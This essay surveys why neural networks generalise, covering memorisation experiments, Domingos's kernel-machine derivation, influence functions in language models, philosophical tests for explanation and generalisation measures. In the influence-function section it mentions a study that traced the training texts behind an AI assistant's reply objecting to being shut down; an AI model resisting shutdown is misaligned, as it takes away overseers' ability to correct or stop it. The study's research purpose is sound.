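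Another experiment by Feldman and Zhang shows that training examples affect predictions mainly through the features. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on each of the 4,000 subsets. This found 38 training images with memorisation values above 0.25, whereas retraining the whole network had found 18,099. The frozen features had already placed most memorised images near others of their class. Leave-one-out scores that keep the features fixed therefore miss nearly all of this dependence, which confirms the concern about them. Retraining only the last layer also found 457 pairs of images with influence above 0.15, but most of these pairs did not look alike.

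### Every prediction as a sum over training examples

Pedro Domingos made a much more general claim in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020). He argued that a network trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel method, which memorises the training data and predicts with a weighted sum of similarities to it. The derivation needs only the chain rule:

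1. With very small steps, training moves the weights *w* against the gradient of the average loss. For *N* examples, d*w*/d*t* = −(1/*N*) Σ ℓ′ₙ ∇*f*(*x*ₙ). Here ∇*f*(*x*ₙ) shows how the output at *x*ₙ depends on the weights, and ℓ′ₙ how the loss on that example depends on its output. For half the squared error, ℓ′ₙ is the current prediction minus the label.
2. The output at a new input *x* therefore changes at the rate ∇*f*(*x*) · d*w*/d*t* = −(1/*N*) Σ ℓ′ₙ *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ₙ), where *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ₙ) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*ₙ) is the neural tangent kernel at time *t*.
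3. Adding up these changes from the start of training to its end at time *T* gives *f*_*T*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) − (1/*N*) Σ ∫₀^*T* ℓ′ₙ(*t*) *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ₙ) d*t*.
4. The path kernel is the total similarity over training, *P*(*x*, *x*ₙ) = ∫₀^*T* *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ₙ) d*t*. With it, the result becomes *f*_*T*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + Σ *a*ₙ *P*(*x*, *x*ₙ), where *a*ₙ is −1/*N* times an average of ℓ′ₙ over training, weighted by *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ₙ).

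*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* points out that two inputs can be similar in this sense even if they are far apart in the input space.

A linear model of the three mangoes shows what this sum can look like. Suppose the model starts at zero and learns a weight for colour, a weight for softness and a constant. Its kernel never changes during training, and is the product of the two colours plus the product of the two softnesses plus 1. Training ends at the formula 1 − colour − softness, which is the same as

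3*K*(*x*, U) − *K*(*x*, V) − *K*(*x*, W).

Mango Q, at (0.9, 0.8), has similarities of 1, 1.9 and 1.8 to U, V and W, so its output is 3 − 1.9 − 1.8 = −0.7. The largest term, 3, comes from U, the training mango farthest from Q. A weighted sum over all the training examples therefore need not depend mainly on the nearest ones.

The terms do not show the effect of removing an example either. Deleting U's term would change the output at Q to −3.7, but retraining without U gives an output of 0, because both remaining labels are 0 and the model never moves from zero. The results differ because removing an example changes the errors on the other examples during training, which changes their terms too.

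The formula also differs from an ordinary kernel method, in which each training example has one fixed coefficient. In Domingos's version, *a*ₙ depends on the new input *x*, because the average in step 4 uses *K*ₜ(*x*, *x*ₙ). Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, find this dependence hard to interpret and note that only the network's rate of change at a given moment, as in step 2, is exactly a kernel machine. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) calls it an open question whether Domingos's construction goes beyond the usual class of kernel machines.

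Later work has brought the theorem closer to real training without removing this difficulty. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact formula for training with steps of ordinary size, but the formula needs a separate kernel machine for every step. *On Interpolation Formulas* covers random batches and popular training methods such as Adam. It describes the average output over many training runs, up to an error proportional to the step size. Its assumptions exclude ReLU networks.

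A more serious objection is that the similarity depends on the whole course of training. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025), which uses a closely related kernel, states that the path the weights take depends on the training algorithm, the training set and the training time. One therefore has to train the network before calculating which examples count as similar to a new input. Changing a single label can alter the path, which can change the similarity of every pair of inputs.

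The theorem takes the learned distance as given, although most of the accuracy seems to come from that distance. For infinitely wide networks, the kernel is known beforehand, so one can ask whether it suits the task, but that isn't the case here. The derivation also doesn't assume that the labels are correct, so it applies equally to a smooth network that has memorised random labels.

### Influence in language models

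Researchers can't retrain a large language model thousands of times, so they usually estimate influence from a single trained model. An influence function estimates how an output would change if one training text had slightly more weight. Up to its sign, it is

∇*f*(*w*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*, *w*),

where *f* measures the output, ℓ(*z*, *w*) is the loss on training text *z*, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. Without *H*, this is the overlap of two gradients, much like the similarity in Domingos's derivation at the end of training.

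Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, compared such estimates with real retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact. One pattern was the use of words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. The largest model preferred the correct sentence in 86% of pairs when trained on the full corpus, but in 54% when trained without those sentences. Guessing would give 50%. So the model depended on this group of examples.

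The model's knowledge of facts depended less on the sentences that state them. The model trained on Wikipedia knew about 660 of 3,221 facts that its training data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that named both parts of a known fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that named only one part, unless that name was very common. The retrained model lost only 261 of the 660 facts. The filter may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed some answers from how common they are. But the model evidently did not need a direct statement of each fact.

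They then checked which training sentences the influence functions ranked highest for the facts the model had lost. With the method they found most consistent overall, only 19% of the top ten sentences named both parts of the fact, while 66% named just one, for instance Paris but not France. The model may have learned from the sentences that named just one part, or the estimates may have been wrong. The retraining cannot settle this, because it removed many sentences of both kinds together.

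For grammar, many of the highly ranked sentences that lacked the exact pattern contained a related one. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model with "the boy hurt himself". Misra and Mahowald found direct evidence of such help in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024). They removed all phrases like "a beautiful five days" from the training data, and the models still learned the construction from related ones. If predictions depended strictly on the nearest examples, removing them all should have hurt performance much more.

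The estimates are often unreliable. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the estimates performed poorly in most of the settings they tested, partly because a change in the weights need not change the model's behaviour. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing the data. Ilyas and Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) presents a more exact method, which predicts almost perfectly how removing data would change a specific model, including a language model. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not use it, because it is hard to apply to many questions at once.

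Subject to these limits, the estimates for larger models suggest that similar wording matters less as models grow. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) examined four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. One test used a reply in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the reply but had a related theme. They included a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

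Grosse and colleagues also found that the influence was spread over many texts. In the eight cases they plotted for the largest model, no text had an estimated influence above 1. An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the text would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7. Influences above 0.1, an increase of about 11%, were rare. However, they searched only part of the training data. They also checked their estimates against the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model, not against full retraining, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations during training.

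*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked five million training documents by their estimated influence on how two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, answered 40 factual and 40 simple mathematical questions. The 500 most influential documents for a factual question contained its answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For the mathematical questions, they contained the answer only twice for the smaller model and never for the larger, even though some of the answers were elsewhere in the five million documents.

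Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematical question tended to influence its answers to others that needed the same procedure with different numbers. When the task was to find the slope of a line through two points, the 100 most influential documents included code or a formula for slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and in all 20 for the larger. Similar wording mostly did not explain this shared influence, since control questions that looked alike but needed no reasoning mostly did not show it.

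Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models reason by combining procedures from many documents rather than by retrieving answers. They acknowledge that the models might instead rely on rare documents missing from the sample. Sindlinger and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the conclusion, because influence functions often fail to find data that retraining has shown to matter. If the conclusion is right, the training texts that matter for a calculation are "near" it only in the sense that they use the same method.

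### Whether interpolation rules out anything new

These technical accounts don't imply that a network only interpolates and so cannot produce anything new, though people sometimes infer this from them. Courtois and colleagues write that all networks trained on labelled examples can be seen as "mere interpolators", but reproducing every training label doesn't determine a network's outputs for other inputs. The weights in Domingos's sum can be large or negative, so an output need not lie between the labels, as with mango Q. Even a strict neighbour rule can create something new if it works on small parts, as in the image mosaics of Kamb and Ganguli. A language model likewise builds its answer one token at a time and can combine familiar tokens into a new argument.

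On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The conjecture had been open, so the training data contained no proof to copy. The result does not show whether Claude's individual predictions resemble weighted sums over training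 examples, but if they do, such sums can contribute to new mathematics.

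## What separates an explanation of generalisation from a redescription of the network?

A description of a network can be exact without explaining why the network generalises. A list of the network's weights, for example, is enough to calculate every output. Yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers have complete access to the weights and still do not understand the networks. Domingos's sum over training examples is a neater description, but it leaves the same question open because it applies equally to a network that has memorised random labels.

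### Four tests

Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a long tradition in the philosophy of science that treats an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. A good answer shows why we should have expected what happened. An account of why networks generalise should therefore pass four tests:

- Contrast: it should distinguish networks that generalise from networks that do not. Someone who asks why a network generalises usually wants to know why it did so when another network with the same training accuracy did not. A property that both networks share can't answer that.
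- Prediction: it should predict test performance before anyone sees the test labels. Otherwise one can adjust it to fit any result.
- Intervention: it should let us work out what would change if the data or the training changed.
- Circularity: it should not assume the fact that we want it to explain.

The intervention test comes from the philosopher James Woodward, who argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle back up does not prevent the storm, so the barometer reading does not explain it.

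A method can predict how well a network generalises without explaining why it does. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, describes a way to estimate a network's test error without test labels by training two networks and counting how often they disagree on new images. The estimate is very precise, but it doesn't explain why both networks are right about most images.

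Nagarajan also gives a clear example of circularity. Measuring a network's accuracy on labelled examples it did not train on gives a very tight bound on its error. As an explanation, this amounts to saying that the network does well on new data because it does well on new data. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the network had in training, but later questions this rule. The rule does seem too strict, since an explanation may need general facts about photographs that nobody gave the network.

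The predictions need not be exact. Nagarajan suggests that a bound can be far too large and still be informative if it rises and falls with the real gap between training and test error. It should grow when labels get noisier and shrink when the training set gets larger. Many measures based on the size of the weights fail this check because they do not shrink with more training data.

### When a redescription explains

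A redescription can sometimes explain. The philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher argued in the 1970s and 1980s that to explain is to unify, which means deriving many separate facts from a few common patterns. Newton's law of gravity is an explanation in this sense because it accounts for falling apples, tides and planetary orbits.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a related view, in which explaining something means compressing it. For example, an equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's position at each moment. But the short version must also help someone grasp the pattern, unlike a zip file, which is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

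A redescription can make a pattern obvious without adding information, as counting the ones in a string does for parity. Some redescriptions make things easier to calculate. The leave-one-out formula for kernel methods only rearranges the equations that define the method, but it lets us calculate the effect of removing an example without retraining, which answers a question about intervention.

For neural networks, Ayonrinde and Jaburi add a condition they call explanatory faithfulness. An explanation should match the network's intermediate steps, because two procedures can give the same outputs in different ways. For example, several different last-layer rules made nearly the same predictions from tidy features.

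Unification can also make the contrast test harder to pass. A fact that holds for every ReLU network does not distinguish the networks that generalise from those that don't.

### Same architecture, same fit, different accuracy

The contrast test requires pairs of networks that differ in generalisation and in as little else as possible. The random-label experiment provides one such pair, but its two networks were trained on different labels. Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, built a pair in which both networks fit the same correct labels.

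They did this by "poisoning" the training. The deliberately bad network had two goals: to classify the training images correctly, and to misclassify a separate set of images from the same source. With photographs of house numbers (SVHN), the results were:

| ResNet18 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 97.1% |
| Poisoned training | 100% | 28.2% |

The two networks had the same architecture, starting weights and training settings apart from the poison, so these shared features and the exact fit cannot together explain the 97.1%. The bad network learned from extra examples, so the experiment does not show that ordinary training might produce such a network by accident. Huang and colleagues trained another image network with 13 optimisation methods, and every version generalised far better than a linear model with about as many parameters as ResNet18.

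They propose that the networks differ in flatness, meaning how little the training loss changes when the weights change slightly. On a small two-dimensional problem, the good network's boundary between the classes was far from the training points. The bad network's boundary passed close to nearly all of them, so a slight change in the weights would make it misclassify many. The house-number networks showed the same difference in flatness. Flat solutions also take up much more of the space of possible weights, which would make them easier to find in training.

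Flatness passes the contrast test here, but the comparison may be confounded. The poisoned data forced the network to fit many additional wrong answers, which could have made both the solution sharp and the test accuracy low without either causing the other.

Huang and colleagues' next experiment is closer to what Woodward asks for. If networks tend to learn boundaries far from the data, they should fail when there is no room for such a boundary. Huang and colleagues arranged red and blue points in rings and narrowed the gap between the two inner rings. The network had learned a neat circular boundary when the gap was wide, but with a narrow gap it picked out red points individually, with its boundary far from the more numerous blue ones. This is only a toy problem in two dimensions, but the account correctly predicted the effect of a change in the data.

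Salman, Zhang and colleagues tested interpolation more directly in *Towards Quantifying Intrinsic Generalization of Deep ReLU Networks* (2019). They trained small ReLU networks on 1,000 MNIST digits, with either the true labels or random ones. Accuracy on new digits was about 90% with true labels and about 10% with random ones. They then drew lines through pairs of training images with the same label and measured how far along each line the network kept giving that label, a distance they called the generalisation interval.

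The intervals were nearly the same in both cases, and CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. Salman and colleagues conclude that networks generalise by interpolation even when the labels are random. This conclusion depends on using "generalise" to mean giving stable answers around the training points. If it means predicting new labels correctly, their result counts against the explanation, because the same interpolation between pairs occurred at 90% accuracy and at 10%.

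Other measurements in the same study did separate the networks. One used triangles whose corners were three training images with the same label. Along lines joining the midpoints of two sides, the intervals were much shorter with random labels than with true ones. When the group shrank the digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 14 × 14 or 7 × 7, the pairwise intervals also became shorter with random labels but hardly changed with true ones. Salman and colleagues suggest that lines between examples rarely come near one another in high dimensions but often do in low ones, where points with other labels interrupt the intervals. Whether "interpolation" passes the contrast test therefore depends on where one measures it.

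### Measures that try to predict generalisation

A more systematic approach is to calculate a number from each of many trained networks and check whether it correctly ranks them by how well they generalise. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 networks. The main comparison used 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of seven settings, such as depth and learning rate, with three possible values each.

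The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the gap between training and test accuracy. A value of 1 means the measure orders every pair of networks correctly, −1 means it orders every pair in reverse, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The last column averages over comparisons in which only one setting changes.

| Measure | All networks | One setting at a time |
|---|---|---|
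| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Spectral bound (how much the layers can stretch their inputs) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Path norm (total weight of all paths from input to output) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Depth alone, with random guesses otherwise | 0.362 | 0.11 |
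| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.714 | 0.487 |

Sharpness, the opposite of flatness, did best among the real measures here, ordering about 74% of pairs correctly. The spectral bound comes from a theorem about generalisation, but networks with larger bounds usually generalised better, the reverse of what one would hope.

A measure that captured only a network's depth would do almost as well as the path norm across all networks, as the row for depth shows. Depth affects both the measure and the generalisation gap, so the two can be correlated even if neither influences the other. In comparisons between networks that differ in one setting, the score for depth alone drops to 0.11. Jiang and colleagues call their controls only a small step towards finding causes.

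Later work found that even the better measures are sensitive to small changes in training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet50 on pictures of clothing and varied the training in ways that barely affected test error. With one optimiser, the path norm started at about 100,000 for small training sets. With another it was near 0.1, and a lower learning rate brought it back above 100,000. They also proved that, for networks whose layers rescale their activations, a change to the training can make the weights grow enormously without altering any prediction. A measure that can change by orders of magnitude while the predictions stay the same is not what makes those predictions correct.

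*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition that tested the geometric accounts. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number. All the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, yet two with the same architecture could differ by up to 20 percentage points in test accuracy. The score, out of 100, measured how much the number added to what the training settings already showed about which of two networks had the larger gap between training and test accuracy.

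The winners were Natekar and Sharma (2020), who describe their entry in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*. They multiplied two quantities, both of which are close to the ideas in the neighbour accounts:

- The clustering of the classes in feature space. For two classes, this is the sum of their spreads divided by the distance between their averages. If the spreads are 1 and 2 and the averages are 6 apart, the value is 0.5, and lower values mean tidier clusters.
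- The error on midpoints. They blended pairs of training images from the same class, half and half, and counted how often the network gave the blend a different label.

On the four final tasks, the product scored 44 for flowers, 13 for pets, 9 for clothing and 26 for CIFAR-10. These scores are far below 100, but they show that clustering and behaviour between training examples carry some information about test accuracy. On an earlier task with house numbers, the product scored 32, a sharpness measure scored 16 and a classical measure of capacity scored 0.

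The product scored 0 on an earlier task that also used CIFAR-10 but had networks with a different architecture. On those same networks, the clustering score was about 2 in the first layer and 25 in a layer close to the output. Natekar and Sharma warn that the features just before the output may form tight clusters whether or not a network generalises. This fits the evidence that neural collapse on training images need not carry over to new ones.

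They also expect their midpoint test to detect random labels, because a blend that includes a wrongly labelled image should often be misclassified. But Salman and colleagues found that the network usually kept the random label along lines between pairs of images. Their networks had only 1,000 training images, which leaves more room between examples, so both could be right for different amounts of data. None of the competition's tasks used random labels, so its results cannot resolve the disagreement.

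### Why a measure needs assumptions about the data

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves that no estimate of generalisation can be accurate for every problem if it depends only on the training set, the trained network and the set of functions the network could have learned. If the network can fit any labels on at least twice as many inputs as there are training examples, every such estimate is wrong by about 12.5 percentage points or more for a large share of the possible combinations of data and training method.

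Suppose there are 100 equally common inputs, and a network has fitted the labels of 50. If its answers on the other 50 are all correct, its error over all 100 is 0%. If the true labels of those 50 were instead set by coin flips, about 25 of its answers are wrong and its error is about 25%. The network and the training set are the same in both cases, so an estimate computed only from them is the same too. The best compromise is 12.5%, which is off by about 12.5 percentage points in either case.

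Knowing the training method helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues also proved that if a method learns certain rich families of functions well, no estimate of how well it generalises can be accurate on every distribution of data. They recommend bounds for specific combinations of training method and data, but acknowledge that their theorems can be read in other ways.

This is consistent with the results of the competition, which required only the right order on a few natural datasets. But it matters for the four tests, because even a careful description of a trained network's geometry can't by itself guarantee that the network's predictions are correct. An explanation also needs a claim about the world, for example that photographs which are close by some measure usually show the same kind of object.

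Zhang and Louis report that one well-regarded measure of trained networks gave nearly the same values for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, although the test errors clearly differed. Another measure, based on how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training labels, put the three datasets in the right order. However, it ignores the details of training, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if we trained the same network differently. The 2026 paper *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* describes the need for a measure that works across architectures and datasets as still unmet.

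### Testing one statement

To see how the tests work in practice, take the statement that a ReLU network computes a linear function on each polytope.

A description of a network doesn't explain generalisation if it applies equally to networks that generalise and networks that don't. This was the objection to the polytope lens, since even a network with random weights has linear pieces. Networks with smooth activation functions can also generalise, even though they have no exactly linear pieces.

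The statement also does not predict test performance. Changing one weight can change the prediction for a new example without changing the polytopes or the training fit, as with unit *h*₃ in the mango network. The statement is therefore compatible with any test accuracy.

The intervention test gives a mixed result. At mango Q, the network's output is softness − 0.3, so making Q slightly softer raises the output by the same amount, and making it slightly browner has no effect. The statement therefore helps to explain how the output responds to small changes in an input. But it would remain true if we shuffled the training labels, doubled the dataset or stopped training early, so we can't use it to work out how those changes would affect generalisation.

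It does avoid circularity, because it follows from the architecture and uses no test labels. That alone shows little, since the same is true of the number of layers.

One can turn the statement into the start of an explanation by adding a claim about how training arranges the linear pieces. Salman and colleagues provide a useful equation for this. If *J*(*x*) is the matrix of slopes in the polytope that contains *x*, and we leave out the thresholds, the output at a new point *x* differs from the output at a training example *x*₁ by

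(*J*(*x*) − *J*(*x*₁))*x*₁ + *J*(*x*)(*x* − *x*₁).

The first term comes from moving into a different polytope and is zero if both points are in the same one. The second comes from the distance between the points. If the terms are small or cancel out, the network usually gives the new point the same label as the training example.

Suppose someone claims that training on true labels keeps this total small in the regions where new images of the same class fall. We could test this by measuring the total between training images and unlabelled new ones in each of the two house-number networks, then using the results to predict which network generalises. We could also shuffle some of the labels, retrain and see whether the total grows as expected. Measuring only along lines between pairs of training images might miss the difference between the networks, as the generalisation intervals did.

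The argument becomes circular if we define the relevant regions as the places where the network classifies new images correctly. We would still need evidence from outside the network that images in those regions usually belong to the same class as the training images around them. We would also need to explain why training keeps the output stable there and not in other directions.
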